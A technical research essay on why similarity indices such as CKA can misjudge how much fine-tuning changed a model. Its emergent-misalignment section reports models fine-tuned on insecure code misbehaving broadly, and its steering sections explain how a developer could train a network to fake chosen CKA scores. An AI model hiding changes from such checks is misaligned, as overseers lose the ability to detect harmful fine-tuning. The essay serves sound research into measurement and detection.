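An outlier neuron can make a large change look small or a small change look large. Suppose a layer has 768 uncorrelated neurons, one with variance 100 and the rest with variance 1. In one case, fine-tuning leaves the outlier unchanged and replaces the other 767 neurons with unrelated signals of the same variance. In the other, fine-tuning only divides the outlier's activations by 10, which reduces its variance to 1. With enough examples, the scores are as follows.

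| Index | 767 neurons replaced | One neuron shrunk tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | 1.77 | 0.10 |
| Linear CKA, each neuron scaled to variance 1 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

CKA ranks the two cases in the wrong order, while Procrustes distance ranks them correctly. CKA is high when 767 neurons have lost their old content and low when every neuron is still perfectly correlated with its earlier activations.

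Not every outlier is large enough to cause this. If the outlier's variance were only five times that of each other neuron, replacing the other 767 would lower CKA to 0.03. The outlier needs about 28 times the variance of each other neuron to keep CKA at 0.5. Rescaling the outlier also has to be large to lower CKA much. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* reports that the peak activation in the vision-language version of Qwen 2.5 7B is 1.6 times smaller than in the text-only model. Shrinking the outlier neuron by that factor would lower CKA only to 0.94.

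Massive activations produce more extreme errors. In the layer of 4,096 neurons, replacing everything except the giant neuron leaves CKA at 0.99996, while removing only the giant neuron lowers it to about 0.006. A small change in the weights could conceivably remove a massive activation. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that one channel in the input to a particular feed-forward block controls whether massive activations appear, which they do once its value passes a certain level. However, An and colleagues' results suggest that massive activations usually survive fine-tuning.

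Unchanged massive activations may affect published results. Li and colleagues found the largest changes near the output, but they don't describe handling outliers in their CKA calculation. In Llama 2 7B, one of their four models, massive activations dominate the middle layers and fade near the output, so they could produce this pattern even if fine-tuning had changed all the layers by similar amounts. They can't explain every drop in CKA near the output, though. Zhao and colleagues found one in the OLMo 2 family, and *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that activations in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 rise only gradually, to a maximum of 30 to 40 in the final layers.

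### The effect of moving part of the data

Davari and colleagues proved what happens to linear CKA when part of the data moves far away. Let S be a group that contains a share ρ of the examples. Leave S where it is and move every other example the same distance c along one direction. As c grows, CKA between the original layer and the altered one tends to

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/E × √PR

Here m is the mean activation of the examples in S, measured from the centre of the original data, and E is the average squared distance of all the examples from that centre. PR is the participation ratio of the original layer, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along principal component i.

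The limit follows from the definition of CKA in five steps:

1. Center the altered layer Y. Along the direction of movement, the moved examples now lie at ρc and the others at −(1 − ρ)c. For large c, the original activations are negligible by comparison. Let z be the column with ρ for each moved example and −(1 − ρ) for each of the others. Then YYᵀ is approximately c²zzᵀ, whatever the direction.
2. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which is c²‖Xᵀz‖². Because X is centered, the activations of the moved examples add up to minus those of S. Xᵀz is therefore −ρnm, and the numerator is c²ρ²n²‖m‖².
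3. The norm of YYᵀ is c²‖z‖², or c²nρ(1 − ρ).
4. The norm of XXᵀ is n times the square root of the sum of the squared λᵢ. Since E is the sum of the λᵢ, this equals nE/√PR.
5. Divide the numerator by the two norms. The factors of c² and n² cancel, which leaves the limit.

Suppose one typical example among 10,000 moves away in a layer with a participation ratio of 25. After centering, this is the same as moving the other 9,999 away from it, so S can be that one example and ρ is 0.0001. For a typical example, ‖m‖²/E is about 1. The limit is therefore about 0.0001 × 1 × √25 = 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 examples have kept their positions relative to one another.

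A single example has to move very far to lower CKA substantially. If it moves in a direction along which the layer varies little, CKA falls to about 0.71 when c²‖z‖² equals nE/√PR, which happens at about 45 times the typical distance of an example from the centre. Reaching 0.1 takes about 140 times that distance. If one class in ten moves instead, a shift of only about 1.5 times the typical distance lowers CKA to 0.71. A shift of 45 times would be unusual for one photograph, but it is well within the range of massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the affected token's activations reach hundreds or even thousands of times those of other tokens.

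### Davari and colleagues' translation experiments

Davari and colleagues first tested the effect on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two neighboring unit cubes in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cube in a random direction. Distances within each cube didn't change and the cubes stayed separate, but CKA between the original and moved data quickly fell below 0.2. This fits the theorem's limit of about 0.11 for these cubes. RBF CKA also fell when the bandwidth was the median distance between examples. It didn't change with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median, but Davari and colleagues consider that setting much less informative.

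They then took the last hidden layer's activations from an image classifier for 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They fitted a linear classifier to these activations and moved those of one class in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations quickly dropped to near 0, yet the same linear classifier still classified both sets with over 90 percent accuracy. When they moved the activations of only a single image, CKA also became very low, but only at much greater distances, on a scale that ran up to 5,000 units.

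A linear classifier multiplies the activations by its weights, so a shift at right angles to those weights doesn't change its output. Davari and colleagues argue that such a shift could likewise leave the output of a network's next layer unchanged. The argument is weaker for transformers because they usually divide each token's activations by their overall size before each block, so a large shift in any direction would shrink the rest of the block's input.

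Davari and colleagues added the shifts by hand, and they acknowledge that many applications may not involve changes of this kind. Their theorem shows how far CKA can fall without a change in what a linear classifier can do, but not how often fine-tuning produces such shifts. However, a network they trained to reach chosen CKA scores did move part of one class this way.

### Dominant data points in image classifiers

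Outlier examples also arise in ordinary training. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied large image classifiers in which many consecutive layers had a high CKA with one another. In these layers, a single principal component accounted for most of the variance. A few images, which the paper calls dominant data points, had values along that component orders of magnitude larger than the median.

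The dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same design but a different random seed. To check that the background was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues filled whole images with a single colour. In the network whose dominant images had blue backgrounds, solid blue images produced even larger activations, and solid white ones did not. The reverse held in the other network.

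They then recomputed CKA without the dominant images. Removing the top 10 percent eliminated the blocks of similar layers in all three training runs they examined, and in one run removing 1 percent was enough. This shows that the high CKA between dozens of layers depended on a small minority of the test images. Linear CKA gave the most pronounced blocks, but CKA with RBF and cosine kernels was also sensitive to the dominant images.

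The most relevant result for comparing checkpoints is that the dominant images kept changing during training. Blocks were visible early, but the set of images responsible for them stabilized only much later. A low CKA between two checkpoints could therefore mean that a different small group of images had become dominant, even if the network represented most images much as before.

This result may not apply directly to fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues mainly studied large networks trained from scratch on small datasets, and found that starting from pretrained weights reduced the blocks. Blocks can also reflect real redundancy, as in the fine-tuned RoBERTa models that Phang and colleagues studied.

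### Standardising the neurons

The usual remedy for outlier dimensions is to standardise each neuron by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosine similarity then agreed better with human judgments of word similarity, and that the apparent decline in quality in later layers disappeared.

Standardising has two drawbacks. It makes the index depend on the neuron axes, so rotating a layer before standardising changes the score. It also removes changes of scale. In the table above, standardised CKA is 1.00 after fine-tuning has shrunk the outlier neuron tenfold, even though later layers receive a much weaker signal from that neuron. For GPT-2, standardised CKA would not reflect the rise in variance that Rudman and colleagues observed in the outlier neurons.

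The third drawback is that standardising amplifies noise, because neurons that barely vary count as much as the rest. *Geometric Stability* (2026) tested whitening, a stronger procedure that makes the variance nearly equal in every direction. Whitening lowered the paper's measure of how stable a representation's geometry is from 0.98 to 0.50, which the paper attributes to amplified noise. Deleting the largest components instead is no safer, since debiased CKA with the original representation was about zero after *Geometric Stability* removed the top 30, with or without whitening.

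### Dropping tokens or examples

A simpler remedy for massive activations is to leave out the first token. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged activations over tokens and found a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs, because one early token dominated every average. The study therefore excluded special tokens, and the first position in models that predict the next word, before computing CKA, Procrustes and nearest-neighbour scores.

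Excluding the first position doesn't always remove massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024) found that Mistral 7B has them on the first full stop when the text doesn't begin with the special start token. Inserting the start token later in the text produced them on both tokens. It is more reliable to exclude any token whose activations exceed a stated multiple of the median in either model, removing the same rows from X and Y. The same rule would cover dominant images.

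Filtered CKA does not reflect changes to the excluded rows, so it would not show whether fine-tuning created or removed massive activations there. Researchers should report the number of excluded rows, the size of their activations in each model, and CKA with and without those rows. If the two scores are close, the excluded rows have little effect on the result.

### Rank-based and neighbour-based indices

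An index can also limit the influence of outlier examples by ignoring how far away they are. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Triplet Similarity Index. The score is the share of example triplets (A, B, C) for which A is closer to B than to C in both layers or in neither. Two unrelated layers score about 0.5, regardless of the number of examples or neurons.

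Moving some examples affects only the triplets that contain at least one of them. If 2 percent of the examples move, about 94 percent of the triplets (0.98³) stay the same, so the index can change by at most 0.06. If one example in 10,000 moves, the index can change by at most 0.0003, whereas linear CKA can fall almost to 0.

This guarantee covers outlier examples but not outlier dimensions. If one neuron largely determines the distances between examples, it also determines the order of distances in most triplets, and the score can stay high even if fine-tuning has completely changed the other neurons' activations. A triplet index also misses any change in distances that preserves their order.

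Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, instead changed the kernel in CKA. Their version keeps only each example's nearest neighbours and gives every example the same total similarity to them, which limits the influence of a single outlier. In a test modelled on the moving cubes, its score levelled off at a fairly high value as the two groups moved apart, while CKA with an RBF kernel gave a low score. The new version was also much less sensitive to the number of neighbours than an ordinary nearest-neighbour version of CKA.

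Such an index largely ignores the movement of whole groups of examples, which is sometimes the change researchers want to measure. If fine-tuning taught a model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, the two groups could move apart while each kept its internal arrangement, and the score would barely change. The added robustness also didn't help on language tasks. Islam and colleagues compared the indices on a set of standard tests, and their version did best on image models, but RBF CKA clearly did best on BERT and ALBERT.

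## Changes in behaviour that the indices miss

An outlier can keep a similarity score high after fine-tuning has altered most of a layer. Even without outliers, the score can stay high while the model's behaviour changes. The change may lie in low-variance directions, or the layer may rotate while the later weights applied to it stay the same. Ordinary training also tends to store some of what a network has learned in low-variance directions, to which the indices give little weight.

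### Deleting the small components of BERT's last layer

The component-deletion test described earlier is the best-known evidence that indices can miss damage to low-variance directions. Ding and colleagues had to delete 97 percent of the principal components of BERT's last layer, leaving only about 23 of 768, before the damage measured by CKA exceeded the difference between two random seeds. The threshold was about 85 percent for Procrustes distance and 55 percent for PWCCA.

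The gap between CKA and Procrustes distance follows from their formulas. If a layer keeps only its largest components, its CKA with the full layer is the square root of those components' share of the summed *squared* variances. The squared Procrustes distance is 2 minus twice the square root of their share of the total variance. CKA therefore falls to 0.9 when the deleted components hold 19 percent of the summed squared variances, while the squared Procrustes distance reaches 0.2, a tenth of its range, when they hold 19 percent of the total variance.

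Suppose component i has variance 1/i, and the 768 components are removed one by one, smallest variance first. With half of them gone, CKA is 0.9996 and the squared Procrustes distance is 0.10. That distance passes 0.2 when about three quarters are gone, but CKA stays above 0.9 until only two remain.

The thresholds in the test come from models pretrained from different random seeds. Two fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained weights usually stay closer together, so thresholds from such runs would be lower and all three indices would cross them earlier. Only researchers who run a second fine-tuning can use these lower thresholds. Someone who sees a CKA of 0.9996 without a baseline will probably conclude that fine-tuning changed nothing.

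Fine-tuning tends to overwrite components and rarely deletes them outright. In the earlier two-neuron layer, replacing the small neuron left CKA at 0.9999.

### Rotations that the later weights do not follow

The usual argument for ignoring rotations, which Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also make, depends on the next layer's weights rotating to match. If those weights stay fixed, a rotation can change the output as much as the swap of neurons 5 and 9 described earlier, but the layers still count as identical under rotation-invariant indices.

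The simplest case is a single score that decides between two classes. Suppose a model gives four reviews the scores 3, 1, −1 and −3 and calls a review positive when its score is above zero. After fine-tuning, the scores are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so every prediction has reversed. The product of the two columns of scores is −20, and each column's product with itself is 20. Linear CKA squares the first number:

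CKA = (−20)² / (20 × 20) = 1

The other indices also miss this change. RSA with Euclidean distances is 1 because the distances between the reviews haven't changed. The Procrustes distance is 0 because a reflection maps the old scores exactly onto the new ones. CCA can give the new score a weight of −1, which turns a correlation of −1 into 1.

The same reversal can happen inside a wide layer. Suppose a classifier with weights w reads the layer X and predicts the positive class when Xw is above zero.

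1. Let fine-tuning reverse each example's position along w and leave every other direction alone, so that Y = X − 2(Xw)wᵀ/‖w‖².
2. Then Yw = Xw − 2Xw = −Xw. Every score changes sign and every prediction reverses.
3. Step 1 multiplies X by the matrix I − 2wwᵀ/‖w‖², which is a reflection. Reflections preserve inner products, so YYᵀ = XXᵀ.
4. The two Gram matrices are identical, and CKA is 1.

All the canonical correlations also equal 1, so CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA give perfect scores. A fresh probe would do as well on Y as on X, because training would reverse its weights. A less extreme rotation, by 90 degrees in the plane of w and some other direction, would make the classifier respond to that other direction instead. Its predictions would then be largely unrelated to its old ones, but the scores would still be perfect.

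The raw difference Y − X does reveal the reversal. Its squared norm, relative to that of X, is four times the share of the layer's variance along w, so a direction with 1 percent of the variance gives a relative difference of 4 percent. Subtracting the activations directly is reasonable for a fine-tuned model because its neurons mostly still correspond to those at the same positions in the base model.

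*Are the proposed similarity metrics also a measure of functional similarity?* (Yellapragada, 2020) compares two cat-versus-dog classifiers that share a frozen, pretrained image model and differ only in the weights after it. One was trained on the true labels and the other on swapped labels. CKA and CCA between their features were both 0.99, but the rank correlation between their outputs was −0.95.

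In this experiment the layer stays fixed and the later weights change, which is the reverse of the reflection case. The high CKA was guaranteed because the two networks shared the layer on which Yellapragada computed it. Computing CKA later in the network would not have helped much. If the linear correlation between the two networks' scores was also about −0.95, linear CKA on the scores would be about 0.90.

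### Simple features and the share of variance

The deletion test shows that an index can ignore small components, but not whether networks keep anything important in them. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that they do. They trained small networks to report two facts about lists of 32 binary digits. The easy one was the value of a particular digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd.

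*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up aimed at neuroscientists, describes networks that learned both an easy and a hard task perfectly, judged on lists they hadn't seen. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components of one network, it still answered the easy question perfectly, but its answers to the hard one were at chance until they kept at least four.

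The low-variance feature was no less important to the output. The researchers pushed the activations along each feature's direction and could reverse the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the other. Reversing the answers about the low-variance feature took a smaller push. A low-variance feature is therefore harder to detect with a similarity index, and a small update can more easily reverse the network's answers about it.

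Suppose a layer has an easy feature with variance 50 and 45 other directions with variance 1 each. Fine-tuning then teaches the model a hard task, which adds one new direction with variance 5 and leaves the others unchanged. CKA between the layer before and after fine-tuning is √(2,545/2,570), or about 0.995, even though the model can now do the hard task.

Lampinen and colleagues also used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of features. Two networks that each computed two hard features scored as less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy ones. The pattern was much the same with Euclidean and cosine distances. In the 2025 paper, a network trained on one easy and one hard task looked very similar to a network trained on only the easy task and very different from one trained on only the hard task. Someone who relied on RSA would conclude that the first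 two networks do nearly the same thing, even though one performs a task that the other can't.

Features that the networks learned first generally took up more variance, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between it and the easier one. Features present in 10 percent of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. Fine-tuning usually follows a long pretraining and may teach behaviour that applies only to rare inputs. This suggests that what it adds will often take up little variance, though Lampinen and colleagues did not test fine-tuned language models.

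The bias towards easier features is common, appearing in both transformers and simpler networks, but it is not universal. Fully trained simple networks leaned slightly towards the hard feature when trained with dropout (which switches off random neurons during training) and the Adam optimiser. Image classifiers with residual connections favoured an object's shape over its colour, although colour was easier to learn. A researcher therefore can't assume which features dominate a layer.

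### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

A small amount of specialised training can change a language model's behaviour in many areas. The best-known example is emergent misalignment. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, credit its discovery to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to produce insecure code without disclosing the flaws and found that the models then misbehaved in unrelated areas. Researchers establish this from what the models write. For example, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) collects four answers to each of 240 prompts from every fine-tuned model and has another language model judge them.

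The update to the weights can be tiny. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a study of how robust emergent misalignment is, uses a set-up from earlier work that induces it in Qwen 2.5 14B with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. The adapter adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a weight matrix, so it can move the matrix's output only along the same direction for every token, by an amount that depends on the token.

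Whether CKA would reveal such an update depends on its size. Suppose a layer has 4,096 directions with a variance of 1 each, and the adapter adds an unrelated signal along one of them. With enough examples, CKA is 0.9996 if the added variance is 1, 0.99 if it is 10 and 0.54 if it is 100. The rank-1 set-up multiplies the adapter's effect by a large factor, 256, so a high score is not guaranteed. If the adapter moved every token by the same amount, however, centering would remove the shift and CKA would be 1. This calculation also leaves out later layers, which would turn the change along one direction into more complicated changes.

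Narrow fine-tuning can shift a model's activations in nearly the same way on every input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, built on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Six showed emergent misalignment, and most of the others had learned false facts. The researchers took the average shift at each of the first five token positions and translated it into the tokens it most suggested. Depending on the type of model, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 tokens related to the topic of the fine-tuning data.

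A language-model agent then received these results and could ask the models up to five questions. It identified the broad purpose of the training in 91 percent of cases. An agent without the activation differences did so in 39 percent, even with 50 questions.

The constant shift also affected the models' predictions. When the researchers replaced each fine-tuned model's activations along the shift with the original model's, its predictions on the fine-tuning text got worse. With this change, the Qwen and Llama models' predictions on general text improved, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting.

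Centering removes such a shift, so an index could miss it, but this is an inference from how the indices work. The study's main text reports no CKA, CCA, RSA or Procrustes scores, and fine-tuning may have changed these models in other ways that would lower those scores. The traces also seem specific to narrow training. Broad chat training left few or none, and mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data greatly weakened them.

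*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also studied activation shifts. The shifts on the narrow training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on the broad evaluation prompts, which fits the idea that what a model learns from narrow training spreads along shared directions. This overlap is between two shifts, so it doesn't indicate how similar an index would rate the layer before and after fine-tuning.

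Where researchers did compute CKA, it detected a change. Zhu and colleagues report that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. In the 3-billion-parameter model they examined, CKA between the original and fine-tuned versions on 300 harmful prompts fell from 0.999 in the first layer to 0.46 in the last. The true drop may be larger, because the standard formula inflates CKA when there are few prompts relative to the number of neurons, and each layer had 2,048.

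The final-layer scores were a poor guide to which behaviour had changed. In the last layer of that model, CKA was almost the same on harmless prompts (0.47) as on harmful ones. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it was lower on harmless prompts (0.58) than on harmful ones (0.67). A researcher with only those scores might have looked for the problem in the wrong place. Comparing the two sets of prompts at every layer was more informative. At layer 23 of the smaller model, CKA was 0.82 on harmful prompts and 0.92 on harmless ones. Zhu and colleagues used gaps of this kind to decide where to intervene.

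In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, CKA only pointed to a layer. A different method, which estimates how much each input word contributes to the output, showed that the model had begun to rely more heavily on the word "mild".

### High early-layer scores between very different networks

The most common finding about fine-tuned models is that their early layers score close to 1. Davari and colleagues show that such scores can mean little by comparing three image classifiers with the same design: one trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, one that had memorised random labels for the same pictures, and one with random weights and no training.

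In the early layers, CKA between the properly trained network and each of the others, averaged over five seeds, was fairly high, but the networks' convolution filters, the small patterns that such layers match against an image, looked completely different. Different-looking filters could in principle extract equally useful information, so Davari and colleagues also trained linear probes on the layers. The results supported the conclusion that the features were not equally useful.

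High similarity scores in early layers probably come from similarities among the input images, which even a layer with random weights largely preserves. Part of a fine-tuned model's high early-layer score would therefore be there whatever those layers had learned.

The experiment compares networks that started from different weights, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning changes early layers more than researchers think. The freezing experiments described earlier are better evidence that those layers can often stay unchanged.

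### Whether these cases are artificial

One objection is that researchers built most of these failures by hand. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't involve deleting 745 components from a layer or swapping "cat" and "dog". Davari and colleagues acknowledge this about some of their own examples.

The objection is largely right about the rotation of a whole layer. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work together, and it usually updates the later layers along with the earlier ones. A reflection that spoiled the model's answers would raise the training error, so further training would tend to undo it. The exception is training that rewards the reversed answer, such as when a developer wants to reverse a model's preference. Reflecting the layer along one direction is then a possible solution, though these experiments don't show how often training produces it.

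The objection is much weaker for low-variance directions, because the networks studied by Lampinen and colleagues learned hard features in those directions through ordinary training. Reinforcement learning on full-size language models provides a natural example. In the study by Runwal and colleagues described earlier, accuracy on hard maths problems rose sharply while CKA hardly changed. Changes in low-variance directions are one possible explanation, but the models may also have changed more on their own solutions, which the study did not compare.

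There is also good evidence that CKA can track changes in behaviour. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify pictures in categories it was never specifically trained on. Fine-tuning it for one dataset damages this general ability. Across runs, CKA between the fine-tuned and original models correlated at 0.96 with how much of the ability remained. CKA after the first of six passes through the data predicted the final outcome as well as CKA at the end did.

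Yellapragada compared networks with earlier checkpoints of themselves. As a checkpoint's CKA with the finished network rose, its outputs moved closer to the finished network's outputs, roughly linearly. The slope depended on the architecture, so the same CKA corresponded to a different amount of behavioural change in each. Between separately trained networks of seven architectures, the relationship was looser, with a correlation of −0.75 between CKA and output divergence. Some pairs had the same CKA but quite different divergences.

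These results are compatible with the failures because the damage to CLIP was large and varied widely between runs. On satellite images, a run that updated the whole model kept 41 percent of its general ability, while one that updated only the last block kept 97 percent. An index that mostly tracks large components can rank such runs correctly and still miss a single new behaviour in one of them. A high score is therefore much better evidence that a model hasn't forgotten a great deal than that it hasn't learned something unwanted.

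Emergent misalignment would be a fair test of the indices, because fine-tuning on narrow data changes behaviour broadly. A researcher could fine-tune two copies of a model in the same way, one on the harmful data and one on a harmless version of it, and compute each index between each copy and the original. If an index gave both copies the same score, it would not detect the difference in their behaviour. Data for the harmless version already exist, since *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* uses aligned variants of its narrow datasets to retrain misaligned models.

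## Scores that move while behaviour stays the same

Similarity indices can also mislead in the opposite way, by changing a lot while a model's answers stay the same. Davari and colleagues deliberately produced this error by training image classifiers to reach CKA scores chosen in advance. It can also arise unintentionally, because many different hidden layers can support the same output.

### Steering a CKA map

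A CKA map is a grid of scores in which the entry in row i and column j is the CKA between layers i and j of one network. Researchers use these maps to study how networks are organised. The blocks that Nguyen and colleagues found in large classifiers, for example, appeared in such maps. Davari and colleagues made the map a training target:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and keep a frozen copy of it.
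2. Choose a target map.
3. Continue training with a loss that has two parts. The distillation part penalises outputs that differ from those of the frozen copy. The map part adds up ln cosh(d) over all entries of the map, where d is the gap between the current CKA and the target. For small gaps this is about d²/2.
4. Multiply the map part by a weight λ, which starts at 500. At each step, compare the validation accuracy with that of the original network. If it has dropped by more than a set tolerance, multiply λ by 0.8 to protect the outputs. Otherwise divide λ by 0.8 to pull harder on the map.

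The steering took 30 passes through the data, after 200 passes of ordinary training. Davari and colleagues used the debiased minibatch formula, so small-sample inflation doesn't explain the results. The table gives test accuracy in percent for three targets.

| Network and index | Original | First and last layer similar | All layers similar | All layers dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, linear CKA | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
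| Same, RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 × median | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Same, RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 × median | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| Vision transformer, CKA | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

Raising the scores reduced performance by at most 0.6 points in every case. Lowering them had just as small an effect for linear CKA in the convolutional network, but it reduced performance by 3.5 points in the transformer and 4.2 points in the worst RBF case. A transformer's residual connections pass each layer's input on to the next, which may make it harder to make neighbouring layers less similar.

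Davari and colleagues also steered CKA maps towards drawings, including a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. The resulting maps closely resembled the drawings, and accuracy stayed between 85.3 and 85.7 percent. They then steered the maps of ResNet-34 image classifiers with 2, 4 and 5 times the usual width towards the map of the ordinary-width network. The patterns typical of wide networks disappeared, while accuracy changed from 93.9 to 93.3 percent, 93.7 to 94.1 percent and 93.7 to 93.2 percent, respectively. The maps still resembled those of the ordinary-width network on microscope images of lymph tissue, which are very different from the training images.

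Equal accuracy does not prove equal behaviour. Two networks with accuracies of 85.9 and 85.4 percent could disagree on up to 28.7 percent of the images if they never misclassified the same one. The distillation loss makes that much disagreement unlikely, and a test on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, supports this. The original network averaged 66.0 percent accuracy on these images, and the three networks steered with linear CKA averaged between 65.5 and 66.0 percent.

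### Moving part of one class

Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers they had made similar to one another, using its first two principal components, to see how the network had met its target. Part of a single class had moved far away from all the other images. Nothing in the loss required this, but their theorem on moving part of the data describes this kind of shift.

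The theorem explains how such a shift lowers CKA, but a shift can also raise it. Suppose two layers are unrelated and each has a participation ratio of 50. Now move the same 5 percent of the images, in both layers, to three times the typical distance of an example from the centre. The variance along the new direction is 0.05 × 0.95 × 9, or 0.43, if the rest of the layer has a total variance of 1. With enough examples,

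CKA = 0.43² / (0.43² + 1/50) ≈ 0.90

The two layers still share only which images are far away. The dominant images that Nguyen and colleagues described raised CKA between layers in much the same way, without any steering.

These experiments compare layers within one network, whereas a fine-tuning study compares the same layer before and after fine-tuning. A developer could use the same loss for that comparison by replacing the map with the scores between the pretrained and fine-tuned models. A plot of the first two components would reveal a crude version of the trick, because the displaced examples stand out.

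### Optimising data towards a high score

Reaching a chosen score doesn't require a network. Cloos and colleagues adjusted matrices of random numbers to resemble recordings of monkey neurons. A matrix could have a CKA close to 1 with a recording and still hold less information about the task.

Linear regression without a penalty or held-out data failed in the same way, and regression with both also failed at some penalty strengths. In other recordings, some optimised matrices contained more task information than the recording. Cloos and colleagues suspected that the optimisation had removed noise, but deleting the low-variance components of the recording did not produce the same gain.

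They then pushed two scores towards different targets at once to find out which combinations are possible. On one recording, a high Procrustes score required a high CKA, but the Procrustes score could still vary widely when CKA was high. Faking a high CKA would therefore be easier than faking a high Procrustes score.

The rule depends on the data. In the earlier layer of 768 neurons, shrinking the one outlier neuron tenfold reduced the layer's CKA with the original to 0.30. The Procrustes score for the same change is 0.80 on the scale that Cloos and colleagues use, where 1 is a perfect match.

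### Symmetric inputs

Scores can also differ between networks that nobody has deliberately manipulated. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to compress and then reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Each hidden neuron learned to respond to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the circle. Nothing in the training fixes where the first range begins, so the offset varied between networks.

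CKA between two networks fell steadily as their offsets moved apart, with a correlation of −0.91. The reconstruction error had no visible relation to the offset (a correlation of 0.03). The networks did the job equally well for a reason that one can prove:

1. Shift the preferred angle of every neuron by δ. The new code for an image at angle x is the old code for the image at angle x − δ.
2. Turn the output of the readout by δ as well. The new output for x is then the old output for x − δ, turned by δ.
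3. If the error depends only on how the output differs from the target, and not on their common orientation, the new error at x equals the old error at x − δ.
4. If all angles are equally common, the average error is the same.

The argument applies only to tasks that treat all angles alike. If upright images have a special meaning, the offset matters. For a task whose answer doesn't depend on the angle, such as naming the character, even step 2 is unnecessary.

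More neurons reduce the effect. In the idealised version, where each neuron responds to half the circle, the cosine similarity between two stimuli can vary with the offset by up to (2/n) × tan(π/n) for n neurons, if n is a multiple of 4. This is 0.5 for 4 neurons, 0.10 for 8 and less than 0.001 for 100. But training can undo this benefit. In one experiment, gradient descent with small, noisy batches gradually lined up 15 neurons in four directions. In another, a penalty on activity left only four neurons active.

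After the 15 neurons had lined up, the offset kept drifting during training, and the table of similarities changed with it. This result is the closest to fine-tuning because it compares one network at two times. But the data were perfectly symmetric and the networks were tiny. The paper also shows that CKA varies with image rotation in three large pretrained image models, but it doesn't show that the models' function stays the same. It is unclear what symmetry of text would correspond to rotation.

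### Equivalent linear networks

A network's hidden layer can change without changing its outputs. Suppose a network with two linear layers and no activation function between them copies two uncorrelated inputs, each with variance 1, to two outputs. One hidden neuron holds the first input multiplied by a, the other holds the second input multiplied by b, and the output layer divides by a and b. A network with a = 10 and b = 1 gives the same outputs for every input as one with a = 1 and b = 10, but the CKA between their hidden layers is 200/10,001, or about 0.02.

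The score gives no information about the function unless something fixes a and b. Keeping the weights small would fix them, because the sum of the squared weights, a² + b² + 1/a² + 1/b², is smallest when a and b are each 1 or −1. Any two networks that minimise this sum have a CKA of 1.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed that in two-layer linear networks generally, fitting the training data barely constrains the hidden layer. They found weights that solved the task perfectly while the hidden activations, plotted as points, formed an elephant. Requiring the product of the two layers' weights to be as small as possible still doesn't make the table of similarities unique. It becomes unique only if the network minimises either its weights in both layers or its hidden activations together with its readout weights.

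They then moved through networks that compute the same function, measuring RSA at each step. RSA fluctuated unpredictably for the unconstrained types but stayed constant for the two minimum-norm types. However, a network of one minimum-norm type was never perfectly similar to a network of the other, even when both computed the same function. RSA therefore tracks function only if both networks satisfy the same minimum-norm constraint.

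Braun and colleagues also asked why a network would end up at such a solution. Tolerance of noise in the weights requires it, because the networks least affected by that noise have small hidden activations and readout weights. Accuracy on new data and tolerance of noise in the inputs don't require it. Training methods that keep weights small push in a similar direction, but the analysis doesn't cover how training finds a solution, and a short fine-tuning run may stop well before it reaches one.

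The same freedom exists in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to read handwritten digits, then changed its activations on 1,024 training images to form a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label in the training set. Other changes, such as adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, leave the output exactly the same for every input. If a layer has 768 uncorrelated neurons with variance 1, adding such a neuron, unrelated to the others and with a standard deviation of 10, lowers the layer's CKA with the original to 0.27.

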